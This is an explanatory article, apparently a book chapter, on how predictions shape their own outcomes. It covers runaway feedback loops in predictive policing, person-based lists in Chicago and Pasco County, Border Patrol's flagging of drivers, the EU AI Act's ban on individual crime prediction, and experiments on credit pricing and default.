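*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a ball for every recorded incident, marked with its district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the district marked on it and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball for that district. B's share of the balls is therefore both the estimate of its share of crime and its chance of getting the next patrol. In the model, patrols find crime at its true rate, so the loop can start without any prejudice from the officer.

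Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 20% of days in B, and the urn starts with ten balls for each. With an accurate map, two thirds of patrols would go to B. The table shows how the urn's contents would change on average.

| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 600 | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| 4,800 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

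On day 250 the map is exactly right, but B's share keeps rising. B now gets twice as many patrols as A, and each patrol in B is twice as likely to find a crime as one in A, so new balls for B arrive four times as fast. B's higher crime rate enters the data twice, through the number of patrols and through what each patrol finds. B's share can stop rising only at 100%. A map that sends every patrol to B is performatively stable, as Kehrenberg and colleagues define the term, because all its new data come from B and refitting it changes nothing.

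Ensign and colleagues prove that any difference in crime rates eventually sends every patrol in the urn model to the district with the higher rate, even if the rates are 10% in the first district and 11% in the second. Their proof does not cover how long this takes, which is far longer than any police force will exist. If both districts start with equal numbers of balls, the first district's count would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size before the second received 90% of patrols.

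When rates are this close, the starting records matter much more than the difference in rates. If the rates are equal, the urn settles at a random split, and the starting balls determine how likely each split is. If it starts with one ball for each area, every split is equally likely. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 incidents. Even if their crime rates were identical, the first area's share of patrols would have a 95% chance of settling between about 59% and 65%, and further patrolling would not correct it.

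Discarding old records makes the runaway much faster. If 1% of the balls disappear each day, B's share in the table reaches 90% in a little over a year instead of 13 years. Ensign and colleagues used this rate of loss when they simulated 1,000 days of patrols with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. According to the drug-use estimates, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61% when paired with an area chosen at random, but in both cases its share moved towards 100%. The randomly chosen area had 7 recorded incidents, compared with 609 in the top area, although its estimated rate of drug use was almost two thirds as high.

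### Crimes that residents report

Most burglaries enter police records because a victim calls, whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn model, such reports arrive from both districts every day, so neither can vanish from the data. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, and let w be the weight that the data give to patrol discoveries, with the remaining 1 − w going to residents' reports. B's long-run share of patrols, x, then has to equal its share of new incidents:

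x = [wbx + (1 − w)b] / [w(bx + a(1 − x)) + (1 − w)(a + b)].

The table gives the solution for the earlier example, in which B has two thirds of the crime.

| Weight on patrol discoveries | Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 66.7% |

Even a small proportion of reports prevents a complete runaway, and the error is modest when reports and discoveries have equal weight. For the two Oakland pairs, the same equation gives about 60% instead of 56.7%, and 66% instead of 61%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some error remains as long as discoveries count at all. The size of the error matters more to a police force, and it depends mainly on which crimes the model forecasts.

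Residents' reports can mislead in another way, because people in some districts are less willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Akpinar and colleagues, who generated artificial crimes for Bogotá, Colombia, and removed some according to how often victims in each district report them. The models then predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true level of crime. The simulation included no patrols, so this error can arise without a feedback loop, and correcting only for where patrols went will not remove it.

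### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues remedy the loop by ignoring some of the crimes that patrols discover. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball belongs to the other district. If B receives 90% of patrols, the officer discards 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in A. In the running example, the officer then adds an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 balls a day for B and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for A. This two-to-one ratio matches the true crime rates and would be the same for any other division of patrols.

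When survey statisticians interview some groups more often than others, they give less weight to each answer from an over-sampled group. The police could similarly give less weight to each crime that officers discover in a heavily patrolled area, without discarding any records. Residents' reports don't need this adjustment, because they do not depend on where officers went.

The method also works on PredPol without changing its internal workings, since it only filters the data going in. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times for each pair of Oakland areas. With unfiltered data, PredPol's allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. With filtered data, they were still noisy but stayed near that level.

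The correction removes the distortion caused by where patrols go, but it depends on officers being equally good at finding crime everywhere. If officers search people twice as readily in B, they will record twice as many offences per patrol there, and the filter will treat this as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries or reports do not follow true crime rates.

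### Ordinary hot-spot maps

Police forces mapped past crime and sent officers to the worst places long before they bought predictive software, so the loop is not unique to algorithms like PredPol's. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot maps of the past month's and past year's crime by replaying 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. Each simulated officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and residents reported either 40% of crimes or none. The comparison covered eight scenarios with different numbers of officers and types of crime.

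Both approaches developed feedback loops. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster and might worsen over a longer period. On that measure, though, the bias of the one-month hot-spot map grew fastest in most scenarios. In some scenarios the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

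A feedback loop can also create hot spots where none existed. In a study that Semsar and colleagues summarise, Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crimes at random across a map and sent patrols to the ten places that PredPol ranked highest. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days. When the researchers removed the feedback from patrols to data, no hot spots appeared.

### The Los Angeles trial

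None of these simulations let patrols prevent crime, and all of them relied on assumptions about what officers would find. A trial in Los Angeles used real officers. Between November 2011 and January 2013, PredPol's algorithm and a human analyst each drew a daily map for three police divisions, and officers received one of the two, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds.

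Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they used the other map. They found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the marked squares. On days with the algorithm's map, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment of maps is a strength that the simulations lack.

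Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. In two divisions, arrests per recorded crime were similar whether or not the algorithm chose the squares. In the third, the rate was 8.5% on the algorithm's days and 14.9% on the other days. The comparison is not conclusive, because officers who make an arrest may also record a crime, which raises both numbers. The arrests could affect PredPol's later predictions only if they were for burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles, the only crimes in its data. They could still affect other systems, such as lists of individuals that use arrest records.

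The trial compared two ways of concentrating patrols, so it could not show how either differed from spreading officers evenly. If arrests were already biased on the analysts' days, an equal bias on the algorithm's days would have produced the same result. The trial also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests made up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues think a hidden rise in stops is unlikely, because the share of stops leading to arrest would have had to fall by just enough to hide it.

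The design was also unsuited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Each division switched between the two maps, and reports from every day went into the same records. If the algorithm's patrols had gradually distorted those records, the analysts would have used the distorted records too. To detect such a loop, a police force would have to keep some districts on one system for years and compare them with others. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the three property crimes in the trial, and say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that forecast arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

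### Patrols that prevent crime

If officers patrol a predicted burglary site and the burglar stays away as a result, the forecast turns out wrong because police acted on it. Mohler and colleagues looked for this effect in the Southwest division. The squares on the algorithm's map contained 4.7% of the division's crimes on days when officers did not receive the map, and 3.9% on days when officers patrolled them. The drop is consistent with deterrence, but the counts were 46 of 986 crimes and 38 of 981, a difference that could easily be chance.

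Mohler and colleagues also estimated that patrolling the algorithm's squares for the average amount of time reduced crime across a division by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week, compared with not patrolling them. The estimated reduction for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime, describes the difference between the two estimates as significant. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom ran the original trial, say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

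Another weakness of the 7.4% figure is that only the maps were assigned at random. The time officers spent in the squares depended on how busy they were. They have less time to patrol on days with a lot of crime, so part of the link between more patrolling and less crime may reflect the effect of crime on patrol time.

Stronger evidence comes from research on hot-spot policing more broadly. In a 2012 review, Braga and colleagues found that noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder were reported for 80% of police interventions at hot spots. In one Philadelphia experiment, officers patrolled hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and these areas had 23% fewer crimes than the comparison areas. Few police forces could patrol every hot spot on their maps that intensively.

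*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four approaches, using crime prediction maps from a program called HunchLab. The first group carried on as usual, without the maps. In the second, officers were told at the start of their shift which areas the program had predicted. The third and fourth groups did the same, but also had a car patrol those areas for eight hours a day, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. With marked cars, property crime in the predicted areas was 31% lower than expected, and 40% lower in the eight hours after the patrols ended. The other approaches made no meaningful difference. The estimates are uncertain because so few crimes occurred in such small areas, and Ratcliffe and colleagues doubt that the reductions were large enough to affect whole districts.

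The difference between the marked and unmarked cars fits the distinction between the outcome and detection routes. A marked car deters offenders, while officers in an unmarked car try to catch them in the act. Visible patrols are therefore more likely to make a forecast wrong by preventing the predicted crime, and covert patrols are more likely to add to the records that seem to confirm the forecast.

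Whether patrols raise or lower recorded crime depends on the balance between prevention and discovery. Let r be the number of crimes that residents would report without extra patrols, δ the fraction of those that patrols prevent, and d the number of additional crimes that officers discover. Patrols then change the record by

d − δr.

Suppose that without patrols, residents of a district would report 100 burglaries a month. Patrols prevent a tenth of these, and officers discover two burglaries that nobody would have reported. Recorded burglary falls by eight, the district drops in the ranking, and the next map sends officers elsewhere. For drug possession, residents might report five offences and officers might discover another 40. The record then rises by about 40 even if patrols prevent a tenth of the reported offences, and the district stays on the map. The same software could therefore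 move patrols away once they reduce burglary, but keep sending them back for drug possession because of the offences they discover.

### Patrol maps in 2026

Recent reviews give place-based prediction qualified support. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats it as an extension of hot-spot policing, which has one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology. It finds the results of prediction itself more mixed, and says police forces need to confirm their tools work and pair them with safeguards.

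Governments are still interested in forecasting the workload that crime creates for police. The British Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviewed 62 studies and identified 49 factors associated with events that require police action. Deprivation and income inequality, for example, were associated with more burglary, robbery and theft. The review did not evaluate patrol maps, and it warns that these associations do not establish causes. A force that used the factors to allocate officers would face the problem Lum and Isaac identified in Oakland, where records of police work were treated as records of crime.

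Some of the best-known products no longer exist under their old names. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. HunchLab's owner sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, which renamed it Missions. According to Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018 without first studying how they might behave there over the long term.

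Other agencies now use prediction to choose which drivers to stop, rather than which streets to patrol. Techdirt reported in September 2026, citing a 404 Media investigation, that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass names to local police, who pull over drivers nobody suspects of a specific crime.

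## Lists of people predicted to be dangerous

Some police forces use predictions to choose people rather than places. A list can distort records in the same way as a patrol map, but listed people also receive police attention at home, where relatives and neighbours see it and may react. Lists therefore create more ways than maps do for a prediction to help cause the crime it predicts. They are also harder to study, since a list may hold only a few hundred names and the crimes that matter most are rare.

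### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, widely known as the "heat list". *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The model behind the list, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated how likely people with arrest records were to become homicide victims, not how likely they were to kill someone.

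The first version had two inputs. A man had a "first-degree link" if police had arrested him together with someone who later died by homicide. He had a "second-degree link" if police had arrested him together with someone who had a first-degree link. The model counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It then fitted a curve on which each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. For some people, the estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. The designers distrusted such numbers and capped the score at "500+".

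The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. A central unit then changed the selection using intelligence from officers, and the final list had 426 names.

Officers got very little instruction about what to do with the list. Seven districts sent officers to contact listed people on a schedule, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they noticed a listed person, especially one acting suspiciously, and five did some of both. The RAND team watched 48 presentations by commanders to their superiors, and in over two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give guidance, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, even though a model had picked these people out as likely victims.

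### What the RAND comparison found

The police would not choose at random who went on the list, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group. They took 17,754 unlisted people who had arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, sex, race, arrests, police contacts and risk score. Each person's weight was p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that someone with that record would be on the list, so a person with p = 0.5 counts as one person and a person with p = 0.1 as a ninth of one. The weighted group still had a lower average risk score than the listed people (209 against 269), and the final estimates adjust for the difference.

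The table compares the two groups over the following year. The ranges follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds for listed people, relative to the comparison group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

Only the result for shooting arrests is statistically significant. Being on the list did not measurably protect anyone, and the list did not reduce homicide across the city. Monthly homicides fell by about four after the list appeared, but the same test with invented start dates in the preceding months showed similar falls, so the decline had begun earlier.

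The list identified people at unusually high risk of being killed, but it missed nearly all of the victims. Listed people died by homicide at more than 200 times the rate of residents without criminal records, though only 0.7% of them were killed in a year. Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over that period were on the list.

### Why more arrests prove little

Nine listed people were arrested for a shooting within the year. One explanation is that they really did shoot more people. The weighting should have removed the differences visible in police records, but the central unit also used its own intelligence to choose names, which may have identified shooters whom the records missed.

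The other explanation is a detection loop. Chicago police told the RAND team that when a shooting happened, they looked at the list for possible suspects. For example, a city might have 400 listed people and 400 similar people who are not listed. If the listed group commits 60 shootings and the other group 20, and detectives solve 15% of each group's shootings, they make nine arrests in the listed group and three in the other. If each group commits 20 shootings, but detectives solve 45% of those by listed people because they check the list first, and 15% of the rest, the arrest counts are the same. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two situations using arrest records. If the police had withheld some high-scoring names from officers at random, researchers could at least have separated the model's accuracy from the effects of using it.

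Counting victims offers a partial check, because police generally learn of a gunshot wound whether or not the victim is on a list. Victims and offenders in Chicago overlap heavily, so a real surge of violence among listed people should also have produced more victims among them. Saunders and colleagues found no such increase, and they doubt that the list provoked shootings. They also found that extra contact with police explained almost none of the extra arrests, which fits better with detectives consulting the list than with officers catching listed people on the street. But the estimated effect on shooting victims ranges from a fall of nearly two thirds to a rise of three quarters, so the list could still have caused a considerable increase in shootings.

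The study suggests that the programme "may have improved justice" by identifying more perpetrators. That depends on whether the people arrested were guilty, and the study counted arrests rather than convictions.

Treating these arrests as proof that the list works would be an example of the labelling route. In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil complained that the police arrested scores of people on their lists, then cited the share of arrested people who were listed as evidence of accuracy. The model's designers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests, some of that figure may come from detectives using the list.

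Any distortion the list caused in its own future scores was probably weak in that first year. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a contact card, the form an officer fills in after an encounter, but the first version of the model did not use contact cards. It used arrests, which did not rise significantly.

Bryan reported in *CPD’s ‘Heat List’ Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that the police replied that the RAND study relied on outdated information. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos, whose research had inspired the model, answered that nobody could judge the newer versions until the police disclosed how people got onto the list and what officers did with it. Chicago stopped using the list in November 2019. The city's inspector general reported soon afterwards that the scores were unreliable and that arrests could count against people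 even if they never led to a conviction.

### The visit to Robert McDaniel

The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) tells the story of Robert McDaniel, the best-known person on the list. In mid-2013, two uniformed officers and two other people visited him at his grandmother's house in Austin, a Chicago neighbourhood. According to a summary in Open Casebook, they told him that he was more likely than 99.9% of Chicagoans to be shot or to have some connection to a shooting. People nearby noticed the police attention and began to suspect that he was an informer. Someone later shot him, and he blamed the list.

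If his account is right, the prediction came true through the outcome route. Officers visited him because of the forecast, and their visits damaged his standing with his neighbours, which made him a target. This could happen without any hostility from the police, because a visit meant as a friendly warning would look much the same to the neighbours.

Applying Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy requires knowing what would have happened if the police had never come, and nobody can know that in this case. McDaniel lived in a dangerous area, which had 72 of the 775 homicides that the *Chicago Sun-Times* counted in 2020. The model had also rated him as unusually likely to be shot before the police first visited him. The claim that the visits led to the shooting rests largely on his own understanding of why he was shot. The case is also famous because he was shot, and a listed man who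 had the same visit but came to no harm would have had little to tell a reporter.

The RAND evaluation cannot settle the matter either. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal programme in which a commander and a non-profit representative visited people on the list to warn them, and fewer than 5% of those on the list lived in that district. Even if such a visit doubled a person's chance of being shot, the average for the whole list would rise by less than 5%, far too little for the study to detect. McDaniel's case is good evidence that a list can endanger the people on it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

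### Pasco County

Chicago's police commanders barely knew what to do with their list. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had a much clearer plan and repeatedly visited the people on its list.

The Pasco County Sheriff's Office in Florida had a manual that set out a points system for finding "prolific offenders". According to the *Tampa Bay Times*, which investigated the programme in 2020, people gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being suspects. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date or appeared in five or more police reports, even if only as witnesses or victims. Analysts then used their own judgement to choose the final names. The office also kept a list of schoolchildren it considered at risk of offending, using their grades, attendance and family histories.

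Deputies repeatedly visited listed people and their families without suspecting them of any particular crime. Press reports quoted in Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* describe deputies waking families at night and writing tickets for overgrown grass and missing mailbox numbers. One former deputy described the orders as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." According to the Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm that represented residents who sued, one deputy's performance review presented it as an achievement that a mother had been given so many citations that she was evicted.

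As in the urn model of patrols, each contact could make the next one more likely. Suppose deputies visit a teenager five times and name him in a report each time. Those five reports are enough to raise his score, even though he has done nothing new. If he is arrested for arguing with a deputy during one of the visits, he gains more points. The tickets belong to the detection route, because the grass really was too long and nobody would otherwise have recorded it. The eviction may belong to the outcome route, because losing a home could push a young person towards crime, though nobody has shown that it did so here.

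Four residents sued the sheriff in 2021. The court found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial the question of whether deputies had violated the plaintiffs' rights in applying them. The two sides settled in December 2024, just before the trial. Under the agreement, which the Institute for Justice (2024) published, the plaintiffs received $105,000 and the sheriff confirmed that the programme had ended and would not return in a similar form.

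*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the firm's announcement, presents the agreement as an admission that the programme violated the constitution. The agreement records that the visits went beyond the ordinary permission anyone has to knock on a door and that they interfered with family life and liberty, but also that the sheriff denied liability. No court ruled on the visits, and the case never established how much they had raised anyone's score.

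### Drivers whom an algorithm finds suspicious

US Border Patrol applies a similar idea to drivers it has never encountered. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a national network of cameras that read licence plates. An algorithm compares each car's origin, destination and route with what the agency considers normal, and flags unusual trips for an agent to examine. The agent may then ask local police to stop the car. In what officers call a "whisper stop", the police find a minor traffic violation to justify the stop and don't disclose the tip.

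In 2022, Alek Schott was flagged after he drove from Houston to a small Texas town for a business meeting, stayed overnight and drove home. Sheriff's deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The deputy's stated reason for the stop was that Schott had drifted out of his lane, but the deputy's own dashboard camera contradicted this. By October 2026, a jury had sided with Schott in his lawsuit, according to *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026).

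The Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams use financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Olson, whom Montana police stopped in May 2026, supposedly over a partly hidden number plate. According to an agent's document quoted by Techdirt, the real reason was "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity." Olson works on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking marijuana home to Wisconsin. He now faces charges of driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute. The agency will not explain how it obtained the financial records, according to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*.

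Olson's stop was a success for the prediction, at least in that the police found drugs. But judging the method requires knowing how many other flagged drivers had no drugs in their cars, and how often police would find drugs by stopping cars at random on the same road.

### Whether empty searches count as errors

Nobody outside the agency knows whether Border Patrol records a stop that turns up nothing as a failed prediction, but the way the stops work makes it easy not to. The traffic report gives the pretext for the stop, and the deputy who stopped Schott testified that he referred to federal tips in his reports only as "prior knowledge". The tips passed through a WhatsApp group, and he had deleted the chat from his phone. An officer who finds nothing can send the driver away with a warning, which leaves no obvious connection between the flag and the result.

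The agency has kept poor records of searches elsewhere. GAO's *Border Patrol*, an audit of the agency's fixed road checkpoints, found that the agency had built a tool for recording what closer inspections turned up but did not require agents to use it, and only about half of the checkpoints did. The audit did not examine the flagging of drivers, so it shows a weakness in the agency's general record-keeping rather than in this programme.

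Claims about the programme's success vary widely. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns mattered. A former official in another region knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After the search of Schott's car, the deputy remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

If records are incomplete, the same stops could produce both the high figure and the low one. Suppose police search 1,000 flagged cars and find contraband in 100, a success rate of 10%. If they log every find but only one in 50 of the 900 empty searches, the file will contain 100 successes and 18 failures, a success rate of 85%. An algorithm retrained on that file would treat the patterns of hundreds of innocent drivers as confirmed signs of smuggling. It is not publicly known whether the agency retrains its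 algorithm this way.

A search that finds no contraband can still appear to confirm a forecast if it leads to an arrest and the agency measures its success by arrests. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at Border Patrol's request as he drove for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the cash was customers' payments, and prosecutors brought no charges.

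Officers can also mistake gaps in the data for signs of guilt. In September 2025 an officer who had seen Grace Knowles's "suspicious" travel pattern stopped her on a road trip and asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. Knowles told Stanley that the officer said he had suspected she was lying because the plate readers had no record of her there. She had a museum pamphlet as proof. It is not clear which agency's programme had flagged her.

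### How agencies defend their lists

The best argument for lists is that a small minority of offenders commit most crimes, so police can do more good by concentrating on them. Saunders and colleagues cite a review of "focused deterrence", in which police warn active offenders and offer them help, that found promising reductions in community-level crime. However, police and local people chose the targets in those programmes without an algorithm, and almost none of the studies tracked what happened to the people targeted.

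Some criminologists argue that wrongly listing a harmless person does less harm than overlooking a violent one. Saunders and colleagues reply that this depends on what happens to the people listed. Offering job training to the wrong person wastes a little money, but repeated police visits at night do real harm.

Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman for the sheriff's office who defended the programme in 2022, saying that it connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime. The *Tampa Bay Times* had found that property crime fell by about as much in neighbouring jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. By 2023 the office was denying, in a statement that Brewminate reproduces, that it had ever practised predictive policing, and was citing an outside review requested by the US Justice Department.

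Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, says plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework". One former official described the algorithm as a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents have always followed. The agency also argues that releasing details would help people avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, since smugglers who knew which routes looked suspicious would take others, making the forecasts wrong. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the forecasts work.

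### The EU's ban on predicting individual crime

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, behaviour and movements. Flagging drivers by their routes and bank records closely fits that description. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have actually done.

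The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Systems that combine profiling with other evidence can also remain legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk and requires safeguards such as record-keeping and human oversight. Chicago's list might have fallen outside the ban because officers adjusted it using police intelligence. Pasco's might have fallen outside it because the Act does not count software that only applies human-written rules as AI, and the points system in Pasco's manual may have done only that.

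Human involvement is a safeguard only if the person can check the prediction. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an American immigration officer who testified about using a software lead to choose where to carry out a raid. The software estimated how likely its targets were to be at an address, but the officer did not know what data the estimate came from and so could not really assess it.

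The ban also does not cover forecasts about places that do not assess particular people, so it generally does not apply to patrol maps like PredPol's. Customs authorities may use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are likely to be. A system that flags individual cars on those routes would be hard to classify, because it makes a prediction about both the cargo and the driver.

The Act's widest gap is its exemption for AI that public or private organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does apply if police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A government therefore has some incentive to describe a list of potential terrorists as a security tool and keep it away from the police. Mistakes on such lists are the hardest to discover, because the people on them may never learn why officers keep stopping them.

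## Credit scores and ratings that help cause default

Researchers have been able to measure how much a forecast of default raises the risk of default, because lenders act on huge numbers of these forecasts and record the results in detail. A lender that misjudges a borrower usually finds out within months, because it loses money, whereas a mistake on a terrorist watch list may never be discovered. Lenders can also vary their terms at random, while police forces would not randomly vary how they treat suspects.

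*Performative Prediction* opens with the example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The larger payments then make default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could avoid this problem with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate estimate for each action the decision-maker might take. Here, the bank would estimate the chance of default at each interest rate.

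The bank's own records are a poor basis for forecasting how an interest rate will affect default. Borrowers who paid high rates defaulted more often, partly because the bank charged more to those who already looked risky. An expensive loan may also appeal mainly to people whom cheaper lenders have turned away. Isolating the effect of the rate itself requires setting rates at random.

### An experiment with surprise interest rates

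For *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) worked with a large South African lender. Its typical loan was about $150, a third of the borrower's monthly income. Most loans ran for four months, at 7.75% to 11.75% a month depending on the borrower's risk. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records, offering each a randomly chosen rate no higher than their usual one.

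In the end, 4,348 people borrowed. Software revealed the actual rate, which was lower than the advertised rate in 41% of cases, only after a loan officer had approved the loan and the customer had chosen an amount. Once the paperwork was complete, 47% of customers learned that they could keep the low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

These surprises make it possible to separate the explanations. People who answered the same advertisement but then paid different rates were alike when they applied, so any difference in their repayment comes from the cost of the loan. Comparing people who answered different advertisements but paid the same rate shows whether expensive offers attract riskier borrowers. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, and the rates are monthly.

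| Measure of default | Average | Advertised rate 1 point higher | Actual rate 1 point higher | Promise of cheap future loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −2.8 |
| Accounts in collection | 12% | +0.7 | +0.1 | −2.5 |

Only the promise of cheap future loans had a clear effect, cutting default by 13% to 21%. The evidence that the interest rate actually charged affects default is weak. The one estimate close to statistical significance is for months in arrears, which rose by about 3% of their average for each extra percentage point of interest. Moving a borrower from the lender's lowest normal rate to its highest, a difference of four points, would therefore raise months in arrears by about a tenth.

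The promise gave borrowers a better reason to repay, but it did not make the current loan easier to repay, because that loan's cost stayed the same. Moral hazard is the economic term for this kind of hidden choice about whether to repay. The result suggests another way for a bad score to cause default, since a borrower with no prospect of cheaper credit has less to lose by missing a payment.

For a rough estimate of the interest-rate loop's strength, suppose a lender adds 0.4 points to the monthly rate for each extra point of predicted default, about enough to recover the lost principal on a four-month loan repaid in equal parts. If each point of interest adds 0.5 points to default, as the first row of the table suggests, each point of predicted default produces 0.2 points of actual default. That is far below the slope of 1 at which retraining can fail to converge. A group that would default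 20% of the time without any surcharge would end up at 25%, so the surcharge would cause a fifth of its defaults.

The true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate. It could also differ for other borrowers, because everyone in the experiment had repaid a loan before and nobody paid more than their usual interest rate. Karlan and Zinman recommend repeating the experiment with people like the lender's first-time customers, who defaulted twice as often as its repeat customers.

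### When a bad record disappears

Lenders can also respond to an unfavorable forecast by lending less, which may reduce default because people can't default on loans they don't receive. Laws that delete old credit records make it possible to test this. American credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, David Musto (2004) found that people's scores rose after the removal and banks gave them more credit cards with higher limits. But in the longer run, they fell behind on payments more often than their full records had predicted.

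The result suggests that the bankruptcy record contained real information, and that it may have kept some of these people out of trouble by restricting their borrowing. If the record had been causing their difficulties, removing it should have helped them repay.

Deleting default records also affects people who had none. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of about 2.8 million people. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) found that people who now looked safer to lenders borrowed more. People with clean records borrowed less, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from people who had defaulted, and total borrowing fell.

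### Applicants who leave no record

The South African lender normally rejected half of its new applicants, for reasons such as a poor credit rating, too much debt or a job it could not confirm. It never learned how many of them would have repaid.

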